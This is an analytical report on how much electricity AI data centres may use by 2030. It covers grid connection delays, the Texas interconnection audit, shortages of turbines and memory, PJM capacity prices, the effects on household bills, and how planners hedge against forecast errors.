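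The Base Case is most likely to be too low if agents become a routine part of office work before they become much more efficient. Efficiency gains could also slow once most companies have adopted batching, caching and smaller models, much as the savings of the 2010s ran out. Agents that work through the night might also keep servers busier. If average utilisation rose from 60% to 70%, the accelerators already installed would use about 17% more electricity.

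Gartner, a technology research firm, already expects much faster growth. It forecasts that data centres will use 26% more electricity in 2026 and more than 1,200 TWh in 2030, according to Bahi.

The Base Case would be too high if most people continued to use AI mainly for short answers, or if small models could do most of the agent work that now requires large ones. Some of the work could also move to phones and computers outside data centres. If customers' spending levelled off while each dollar bought more computing without using more electricity, they could use far more AI every year without the additional servers that the IEA expects companies to install.

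## How much can be built and connected

A company that wants to run more AI needs servers, a building to put them in and enough power to run them. Suppose it buys accelerators that would draw 500 megawatts, but the grid connection at its data centre can carry only 200. The company has customers waiting and wants the other 300 megawatts, but until it finds that power, the idle chips add nothing to the world's electricity use.

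Many data centres open later than planned. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that developers planned to open at least 16 GW of large data centres worldwide in 2026, nearly three times what they had built the year before, but that only 5 GW was under construction early in the year. Sightline Climate, the research firm behind these figures, expected 30% to 50% of the projects to run late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction in February. A data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that 11 GW had little chance of opening in 2026.

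Delays were common in 2025 too. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% ran late, and developers quietly changed the target dates of 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Data centres still used 17% more electricity that year than in 2024. Past growth rates already reflect the effect of ordinary delays, so delays are a reason to expect slower growth only if they get worse.

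Delays in the United States seem to be getting worse. Historically, about 72% of the data centres due to open within the following four quarters did so on time, according to Goldman Sachs figures published by the American Public Power Association. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts the share at 50% to 60% for capacity due over the next one to two years. JPMorgan estimated that construction had not begun on about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027, according to KRDO, a Colorado television station.

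A late data centre still uses electricity once it opens. If half of the 16 GW planned for 2026 opened a year late and then drew 60% of its capacity on average, the delay would postpone about 42 TWh of annual use. For comparison, electricity use by all data centres grew by 69 TWh in 2025.

### From a plot of land to a running data centre

A developer first looks for a large site near high-voltage power lines and fibre-optic cables. It then needs permission from the local authority, which may examine noise, water use and exhaust from backup generators. Some authorities have stopped taking applications. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data centres, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The county has one of the world's largest clusters of them.

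The developer also sends the local utility a connection request, which states how much power it wants and when. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new data centre attached and check whether it would cope if a line or power station failed. If it would not, they list the upgrades the grid needs, such as a new substation. Some applicants later withdraw because they have found power elsewhere, and engineers may then have to repeat the studies for projects further back in the queue.

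The next step is to obtain transformers. Long-distance lines carry electricity at hundreds of thousands of volts, and transformers lower the voltage to a level a data centre can use. The utility also needs enough power stations, or contracts with other producers, to supply its new customer.

Once connected, a data centre rarely uses its full capacity. The IEA cites a study of a group of data centres by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation. Those run by the largest technology companies drew an average of 75% of their connected capacity, while smaller sites that rent space to several customers averaged 57%.

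Local authorities set their own timetables for permits, so the table starts with the grid connection.

| Step | Current wait | Region and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | As long as 5 to 10 years in many places | Worldwide, 2026 | IEA |
| Grid study in Texas | On hold since August, pending an audit due in December | Texas, 2026 | DCD |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years on average | Worldwide, 2025 | IEA |
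| Gas turbines, for new power stations | About 5 years | Worldwide, 2025 | IEA |
| Construction | 12 to 18 months | Worldwide, February 2026 | Axios |
| Construction, once permits are in place | 18 to 24 months | United States, 2026 | American Public Power Association |

Developers can work on several steps at once. Suppose the grid connection takes five years, transformer delivery two and a half, and construction one and a half. These steps would take nine years if done one after another, but a developer who orders the transformers and builds while waiting for the grid connection can open after five. Building six months faster would not bring the opening forward, because the grid connection takes longest.

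Where the wait is five years, a developer who applied in 2026 will not get grid power until 2031. Almost all the growth there up to 2030 must therefore come from projects already in the queue or projects that generate their own electricity. Data centres can open sooner where the grid has spare capacity.

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot deliver it where it is needed. Utilities build grids for the few hours of highest demand, which leaves spare capacity at other times. Some grid operators therefore offer "non-firm" connections, which give a data centre power sooner if it agrees to use less, or to switch to batteries or generators, when the grid is short of capacity. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that developers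 are increasingly accepting such flexibility.

Proposed US data centres have secured far more power than the IEA's forecast requires. Projects totalling 183 GW have signed construction or supply agreements with utilities, while roughly 600 GW are still looking for power, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. For US data centres' annual consumption to rise from 224 TWh in 2025 to the roughly 425 TWh that the IEA projected for 2030, their average draw must increase by 23 GW. If new sites drew 75% of their connected capacity, developers would need to open about 31 GW, a sixth of the capacity under agreement. The IEA's figure could therefore prove too low even if most of these projects were late or failed.

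### The Texas audit

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of every data centre in the connection queue of ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid. Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*, reports that Abbott told ERCOT and state regulators to approve no more connections until the audit was complete. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, reports that requests had reached an estimated 474 GW. That was about twice the January total and five times ERCOT's record demand of 91.1 GW, set in July.

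Developers have to disclose who owns and finances each project, how much water it will use and how it will affect the local community. Those who refuse could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). BloombergNEF estimated that the halt could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

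A four-month halt would change little by 2030 on its own, since many of these projects would not have opened for years. The audit's results could matter more, because ERCOT will have good reason to lower its next long-term demand forecast if many developers cannot show that they have money or land. Officials expect the halt to affect that forecast, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026).

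Much of a connection queue can drop out on closer inspection, as happened at Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas. By the end of September, data centres had asked Oncor for 293 GW, almost nine times the highest demand it has ever served, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). For ERCOT's new review, Oncor put forward only 45 GW of large customers, including some that are not data centres. Customers already drawing power accounted for about 10 GW of that.

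### Shortages of turbines and chips

Utilities often need new gas power stations to supply more data centres, and manufacturers cannot build turbines fast enough. According to the IEA, customers in the United States ordered about 54 GW of gas turbines in 2025, a little over 40% of the world total. This implies worldwide orders of about 130 GW, more than twice the 50 to 60 GW that the leading manufacturers can make in a year.

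Data centres caused only part of this rush. About 10% of the American orders were for turbines to power data centres directly. Another 24 GW of orders were in states that have many data centres or are adding them quickly, and utilities there may have ordered partly to supply them. Some buyers also ordered early because they feared an even longer wait.

The plans for gas power stations are larger still. American developers and utilities have 378 GW in development, 50% more than before, according to Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*. The leading manufacturers would need more than six years at their current pace to supply turbines for all of it, even if they sold to nobody else. So many of these plants will not be running by 2030, whatever happens to AI demand.

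A shortage of memory chips limits how many AI servers companies can install, even where power is available. An accelerator needs very fast memory next to it, and the leading systems are on course to go from less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 to more than 1,000 in 2027. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

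Analysts estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year until 2028. The IEA considers this broadly in line with its Base Case, in which companies add around 20 GW a year by 2030. An extra 5 GW of servers, with 60% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, would use about 32 TWh a year. Memory supply therefore allows demand somewhat above the Base Case, but probably not a doubling of the pace of server additions before 2028.

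The Middle East conflict could make chips scarcer. Chipmakers use helium to cool their equipment, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before attacks damaged its plants. Chipmakers have so far kept up production with stored helium and other suppliers.

### Generating power on site

Some developers avoid the grid queue by building their own power stations, nearly all of them gas-fired and in the United States. By October 2026 they had announced more than 100 GW, up from about 90 GW in June, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026). In those four months, the capacity in operation nearly doubled and the capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. Thomas's company, Cleanview, tracks these plants.

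Only a small part of the announced capacity is running. The IEA checked satellite images of 63 planned plants totaling 50 GW. In February 2026, construction had not started on 75% of this capacity, and only about 5%, or 2.5 GW, was complete. If the total in operation was still about 2.5 GW in June, it would have been just under 5 GW by October, or about a twentieth of what developers have announced. This estimate is rough because Cleanview and the IEA do not track exactly the same plants.

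On-site power is hard to make reliable. A gas turbine is available for only 85% to 95% of the year, so a data centre without a grid connection needs spare turbines. It also needs batteries, because turbines respond too slowly to changes in AI servers' power demand. One group of servers went from using 6 megawatts to 30 in a quarter of a second, while the type of turbine that developers often choose takes about five minutes to reach full output.

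All this makes on-site gas power expensive. In the United States, it costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85% of the time, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in states such as Texas and Louisiana. For a 1 GW data centre that draws 70% of its capacity on average, the difference is $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year. But such a data centre can cost $40 billion to $50 billion to build and equip, so an owner may prefer to pay about 2% of that amount extra each year rather than leave the data centre idle.

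Turbines take so long to arrive that on-site power may be no faster than waiting for a grid connection. Some developers use engines, fuel cells or truck-mounted generators instead. The IEA expects on-site projects to cover 6% to 13% of the growth in US data-centre capacity up to 2030, so most new data centres will still depend on the grid.

Unlike the IEA's count of servers, grid statistics miss most of this electricity. A data centre in Tennessee first ran on more than 400 megawatts of its own gas turbines and later received a 150-megawatt grid connection. Grid statistics would show that connection as up to 150 megawatts of new demand, even though the data centre was already using the electricity.

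The missing amount is still modest. Just under 5 GW of on-site plant, including the usual spare turbines, could supply 3 to 4 GW of demand. If that demand were constant, it would use at most about 34 TWh a year, or 15% of what US data centres used in 2025.

### Money for construction

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together, the four companies plan to spend up to $740 billion. A few months earlier, the IEA had put the 2026 plans of a larger group at $715 billion.

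The IEA's forecast requires $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. The four companies plan to spend nearly that much in 2026, although some of the money will go to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. If they kept spending at this level and other companies added their own projects, there would be enough money to meet the IEA's forecast and possibly exceed it. But part of the increase in spending covers higher prices for memory and turbines and adds no capacity.

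The companies can no longer pay for all this from their own income. The IEA expects capital spending to absorb almost all the cash the largest technology companies generate in 2026. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the biggest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. In November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If the AI company fails, the chip company loses both its investment and a customer.

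Investors had already become nervous. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

Falling share prices do not stop construction straight away. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the smaller companies that rent out accelerators lost almost all of the market value they had gained since March 2025. Even so, they and the largest technology companies together planned to spend 75% more in 2026 than in 2025. A company that has bought land, chips and transformers loses money if it leaves a building half finished. Expensive borrowing would mainly affect projects that have not yet started. These include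 many of the projects due in 2028 to 2030, on which the IEA's forecast depends heavily.

### Local refusal

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures restrict construction in various ways, so their number does not show how many gigawatts they affect.

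Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found that 20 US projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, according to the IEA. At $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, those projects would total 2 to 2.5 GW, or more if some were ordinary data centres, which cost less. The total since then is probably much higher. In a Gallup poll cited by Business Report, 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their area.

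A developer whose project is refused can try another town, so counting refused projects overstates how much demand local opposition removes worldwide. But the new site needs its own permits and grid study, which can take years. Refusals also restrict construction more in places with strong grids and many data centres, such as Loudoun County, because few other sites have as much power nearby.

Many governments still want data centres. At least 37 US states offered them tax incentives in late 2025, and the European Commission aims to triple the European Union's capacity within five to seven years. Singapore has invited bids for 200 megawatts of new capacity after pausing new projects in 2019. But China's leaders have warned against building too much, and developers there have cancelled many projects.

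### Demand before and after 2030

The IEA expects these limits to hold back growth before 2030 and sees a chance of higher demand afterwards. The long waits for connections, turbines and memory support the first part, as does the large share of American projects running late.

Goldman Sachs also expects many delays, but its forecast for the United States is much higher than the IEA's. It expects data centres' power demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. By the IEA's figures, US data centres used 224 TWh in 2025, or about 7.2 TWh for each of Goldman's 31 GW. At the same ratio, 66 GW would mean about 477 TWh in 2027, more than the IEA projected for 2030. Electricity use would have to grow by 46% a year, about twice the 22% growth in 2025. That looks unlikely with memory and transformers so scarce, although new data centres could reach 66 GW of capacity in 2027 and only fill up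 with servers later.

The physical limits should ease after 2030. Memory companies are building factories, turbine manufacturers are expanding, and many grid operators are changing their rules so that ready projects no longer wait behind unready ones. Data centres delayed from 2028 or 2029 could then open together with newer ones, but only if companies still want them. If investors lose patience or AI becomes much more efficient during the wait, developers will cancel some of the delayed projects.

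Executives who expect more demand and forecasters who expect delays can both be right. Suppose companies want enough new data centres to increase electricity use by 20% a year, from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 1,207 TWh in 2030. If shortages delay every opening by a year, data centres will use 1,006 TWh in 2030, the amount companies wanted in 2029. An executive who said that AI would need far more than the IEA's 950 TWh would be right about what companies want, but actual use would be only 6% above the IEA's forecast, or about 1% above it with a 15-month delay.

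Executives who were thinking of 2035 may not disagree with the IEA. Executives disagree with it only if they mean that data centres will actually use much more than 950 TWh in 2030. For that to happen, developers would have to finish many more projects on time than they do now, or get much more of their power from on-site plants than the IEA expects.

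## What planners lose by expecting too little or too much

Utilities and grid operators have to commit to power stations and lines years ahead, before they know how many projects developers will finish. In some regions, grid operators also buy generating capacity in advance. Regulators decide which of these costs customers must pay. Fuel suppliers invest in gas wells and pipelines for power stations that may not exist yet.

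If planners expect too little demand, grid operators have to run expensive power stations more often and prices rise. New customers wait longer for connections, and in the worst case the operator cuts some customers off. If planners expect too much, the region ends up with power stations and lines it does not need, which add to bills for decades. A shortage usually costs more per gigawatt than a surplus, but it can end sooner, when new plants open.

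### Why a planner may build more than the central forecast

Suppose a missing gigawatt costs a region three times as much as an idle one. The planner considers adding one more gigawatt to the plan. Let F be the probability that the region will not need it. Building it wastes 1 unit of cost with probability F, and leaving it out costs 3 units with probability 1 − F. Adding capacity therefore pays as long as 3 × (1 − F) is greater than F. The two are equal when

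F = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

The cheapest plan covers demand up to its 75th percentile, the level that demand has a 75% chance of not exceeding.

Suppose a planner's central forecast for a region is 10 GW of new data-centre demand. The planner thinks demand is equally likely to be higher or lower, with about a two-thirds chance of falling between 7 and 13 GW. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, the best plan depends on the cost ratio as follows.

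| Cost of a missing gigawatt compared with an idle one | Percentile to cover | Capacity to build |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 25th | 8.0 GW |
| The same | 50th | 10.0 GW |
| 3 times | 75th | 12.0 GW |
| 9 times | 90th | 13.8 GW |

At a ratio of three, building 12 GW instead of 10 GW reduces the average loss by about 20%. The planner still thinks 10 GW is the best central forecast, and expects some of the 12 GW to stand idle in three cases out of four.

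If asked whether AI will need more electricity than forecast, this planner should say no, because demand is as likely to fall below 10 GW as above it. But someone about to order 12 GW could easily say yes, meaning that the region should prepare for more. ADIPEC's 81% may therefore include executives who think the forecasts are too low and others who accept them but think it safer to build extra. The published results do not separate the two groups, though a second question about how much capacity respondents would build could have done so.

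The ratio of three is an example, and real costs do not rise evenly. The first missing gigawatt might delay a few data centres, while the fifth might cause blackouts. The ratio also depends on whose costs the planner counts. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that the way governments set electricity rates encourages utilities to pursue data-centre growth at the public's expense. If a utility bore only a third of the cost of idle plant and its customers bore the rest, its ratio would be nine instead of three. It would want to build 13.8 GW, although 12 GW would be cheaper for the whole region.

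### Capacity prices in the PJM region

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year in exchange for a capacity payment. PJM normally buys this capacity three years ahead, based on its own demand forecast, so a higher forecast can raise prices long before a new data centre uses any electricity.

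PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the following results for the region as a whole.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Capacity bought × price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

At $325 per megawatt per day, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $119 million a year, compared with about $11 million at the 2024/25 price. A price cap held down prices in the last three auctions. PJM calculates that without the cap the latest price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in the ComEd area of northern Illinois, for a total cost of $29.7 billion.

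Joseph Bowring, whose company independently monitors the PJM market, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest capacity auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). His figure for the last four auctions is $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total cost. These sums include charges for data centres that companies may never build. Some customers avoid part of the cost because their suppliers own power stations or signed contracts earlier.

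The high prices have attracted little new supply. Only about 525 MW of the capacity in the latest auction came from new or upgraded power stations, and PJM fell 6.8 GW short of its target. It expects to operate with thinner reserves and more risk, though not necessarily blackouts. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) explains that investors hesitate partly because they do not know how quickly data centres will grow and partly because PJM keeps considering changes to its market rules. When forecasts are uncertain, customers can end up paying for demand that may never appear while the region still has too few power stations.

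Data centres are not the only reason prices rose. PJM changed how it measures the reliability of power stations for 2025/26, which reduced the capacity on offer. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, estimate that errors in PJM's model cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Demand also explains less than half of the latest increase in PJM's capacity target, which rose by about 3.6 GW while the demand forecast rose by only 1.4 GW. Most of the difference came from a change in how much capacity PJM requires for each gigawatt of demand.

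### Who pays

New data centres can make electricity cheaper or more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a utility's lines and power stations cost $1 billion a year and it sells 10 TWh, so these costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The utility spends another $100 million a year to serve a data centre that is expected to use 2 TWh. If the data centre opens, the utility can spread $1.1 billion over 12 TWh, or 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it never opens, the other customers pay 11 cents.

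Customers might pay 11 cents even if the data center does open. Burgess (2026) writes in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities propose new rates using current costs but older, lower sales figures. In the example, a utility that divided its new costs by its old sales would charge 11 cents and collect $1.32 billion, $220 million more than it needed.

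Researchers disagree about which effect has been stronger so far. *Who Pays for Growth?*, an MIT working paper by Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), links the arrival of data centres in the United States between 2010 and 2024 to utilities' prices, investments and regulatory decisions. It estimates that a data centre's arrival raises average electricity prices by 2.7% and household prices by 2.1%. The average effect is 5.6% at investor-owned utilities. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports smaller effects at publicly owned utilities and none at cooperatives.

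As in the example above, utilities invested more after data centres arrived, and regulators let them earn a return on more property. Prices rose less where the new customers made better use of the existing grid.

At the average US household price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, 2.1% is about 0.4 cents. That is noticeable but less than half of the previous year's 4.9% price rise. The result is also a weak guide to 2030, because most data centres that opened during the study period did not run mainly AI, and the period ended before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect. The 2.1% measures the effect of a data centre's arrival, so planners cannot simply multiply it by the number of gigawatts they expect.

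*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) finds the opposite. It estimates that doubling a state's data-centre capacity reduced household electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024 (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 12.1%). Two of its three authors work for the Electric Power Research Institute.

A simple comparison between states would be misleading, because developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Watten and his co-authors needed something that influences where data centres go but does not itself affect electricity prices, so they used a 1947 plan for America's interstate highways. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which often follow these highways. They then adjusted for each state's population and economic output, since highways affect those as well.

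The method works only if the old highway plan is connected to today's electricity prices solely through data centres. The plan also predicts rather weakly where data centres are in the main analysis. A test that measured only short-term changes found no effect on prices, and the ordinary comparison within states found a fall of just 0.3%, compared with 3.5% from the main method. Watten and his co-authors suggest that the savings take time to appear. The evidence that data centres lowered prices is therefore less firm than the 3.5% figure implies, though it is evidence against a large increase.

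The two studies may differ partly because Meeks and colleagues looked at individual utilities, while Watten and colleagues used statewide averages, which can hide an increase at one utility. Both find signs that spreading fixed costs over more sales keeps prices down. Watten and colleagues warn that utilities could reverse the savings by building for data centres that never come, and that shortages of turbines and transformers now make new capacity more expensive.

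A third estimate lies between the two. Using data on 385 data centres and 42 utilities, researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimate that capacity added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour (0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour). That was about 4% of the total price increase (Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). Industrial customers paid $5.40 more per megawatt-hour. Data centres that rent space to other companies raised prices, but those owned by the largest technology companies had no discernible effect.

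Grid costs can fall on households even when prices rise only slightly. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that a Cornell study of four large US grids found that data centres paid 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs linked to their growth in 2025. Residents paid most of the rest. Poorer, rural households bore a disproportionate share, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

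Future effects could be much larger. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled a scenario in which all 371 data centres announced in Texas (38.9 GW in total) are running by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, almost ten times the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges the rest. When the model allowed new gas power stations near the data centres, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. Developers will probably complete less than 38.9 GW by 2030.

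*The truth about data centers and electricity prices* (Roberts, 2026) describes a model by the consultancy Brattle Group and the Energy Systems Integration Group. The model adds the same very large customer to the grid under dozens of conditions. Other customers' rates fall by about 6% in the best case and rise by about 9% in the worst. The outcome depends mainly on whether the grid has spare capacity, whether the new customer uses as much power as promised, and how much the rules require it to pay.

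### Limiting the damage of a wrong forecast

A utility can set a minimum payment that requires a data centre to pay for most of the power it asked for, even if it uses less. In the earlier example, if the data centre never opened but its contract still made it pay the extra $100 million a year, other customers' costs would stay at 10 cents.

Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts customers using more than 20 megawatts in a separate group. In May 2026 its regulator authorised minimum charges and exit fees for data centres served by Portland General Electric, the state's largest electric utility, according to Quartz (2026). E&E News' *Oregon regulators hike power rates for data centers* reports that under the new rates that followed, data centres pay an average of 29% more and household bills fall by 1.3%, or about $1.91 a month. This saving comes from the higher rates, but the minimum charges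 will be useful only when a data centre uses much less electricity than it promised.

The main objection to such rules is that they leave households with too much of the risk. Consumer advocates argued this in Virginia, where regulators assigned more costs to data centres in November 2025 but also approved a $16 monthly increase in the typical household bill, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers*. A power line can also outlast the contract that justified it, and a bankrupt developer may not pay at all.

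Deposits can discourage duplicate connection requests. Before the latest auction, Utility Dive reported that PJM's staff had suggested requiring large customers to post financial security, such as a deposit or bank guarantee, for the capacity they plan to buy at auction. This was a proposal, so it is not yet evidence of how many weak requests a deposit would remove.

The size of the deposit matters. At $325 per megawatt per day, a year's capacity for a 500-megawatt data centre costs about $59 million, roughly 0.3% of the $20 billion to $25 billion that such an AI data centre can cost. A deposit of that size would hardly discourage a company with the money to build, but it could stop a speculator with no tenant. But it could also stop a small developer with a sound project, while a rich company could still afford deposits in three places for one data centre.

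**Flexible demand.** Data centres that cut their electricity use during the few hours of highest demand require fewer new power plants and make a shortage less costly. If this flexibility reduced the cost of a missing gigawatt from 3 times that of an idle one to 1.5 times, the planner in the earlier example would cover the 60th percentile of demand, since 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. The best plan would fall from 12 GW to about 10.8 GW.

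*How AI data centers could lower consumer electricity prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an MIT modelling study which found that data centres could lower electricity prices by changing when they use power. But progress has been slow. PJM already pays customers who promise to cut their use when supplies are short, but the amount it bought fell from about 7,300 megawatts for 2027/28 to 7,000 for 2028/29. *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (Howland, 2026) reports that the board proposed a curtailment plan for data centres in July 2026. The plan's effect depends on how the federal energy regulator responds. PJM had already dropped a proposal for "non-capacity-backed load", large customers for whom it would not guarantee capacity, after wide opposition.

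Data-centre owners object that idle accelerators are very expensive. If a 1 GW site costs $45 billion, spread over five years, each hour costs about $1 million, and shutting down completely for 50 hours a year would waste about $51 million. But that is less than half of the $119 million that a gigawatt of capacity costs at PJM's latest price. A data centre that could avoid the capacity charge this way would save money, though it might lose customers who need answers at once.

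Planners can commit to the capacity they need soon and decide on the rest when they know which data centres are opening. PJM expects that data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*), but its staff proposed a one-time extra auction for only about 6.8 GW, the shortfall from the last regular auction. PJM sent the auction plan to the federal regulator by early August 2026.

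PJM acknowledges that the plan's success depends on states protecting households from the cost. Bowring wants to go further and take data centres out of the regular auction. Those that could not bring their own power stations would buy capacity in separate auctions under 15-year contracts, so other customers would not pay for data centres that never opened.

Waiting is also risky. If a turbine takes five years to arrive, a planner who orders only 6.8 GW now cannot quickly add more if demand turns out higher. Planners can reduce this risk by securing land, permits and grid studies for the next stage early, which costs far less than building a power station that nobody needs.
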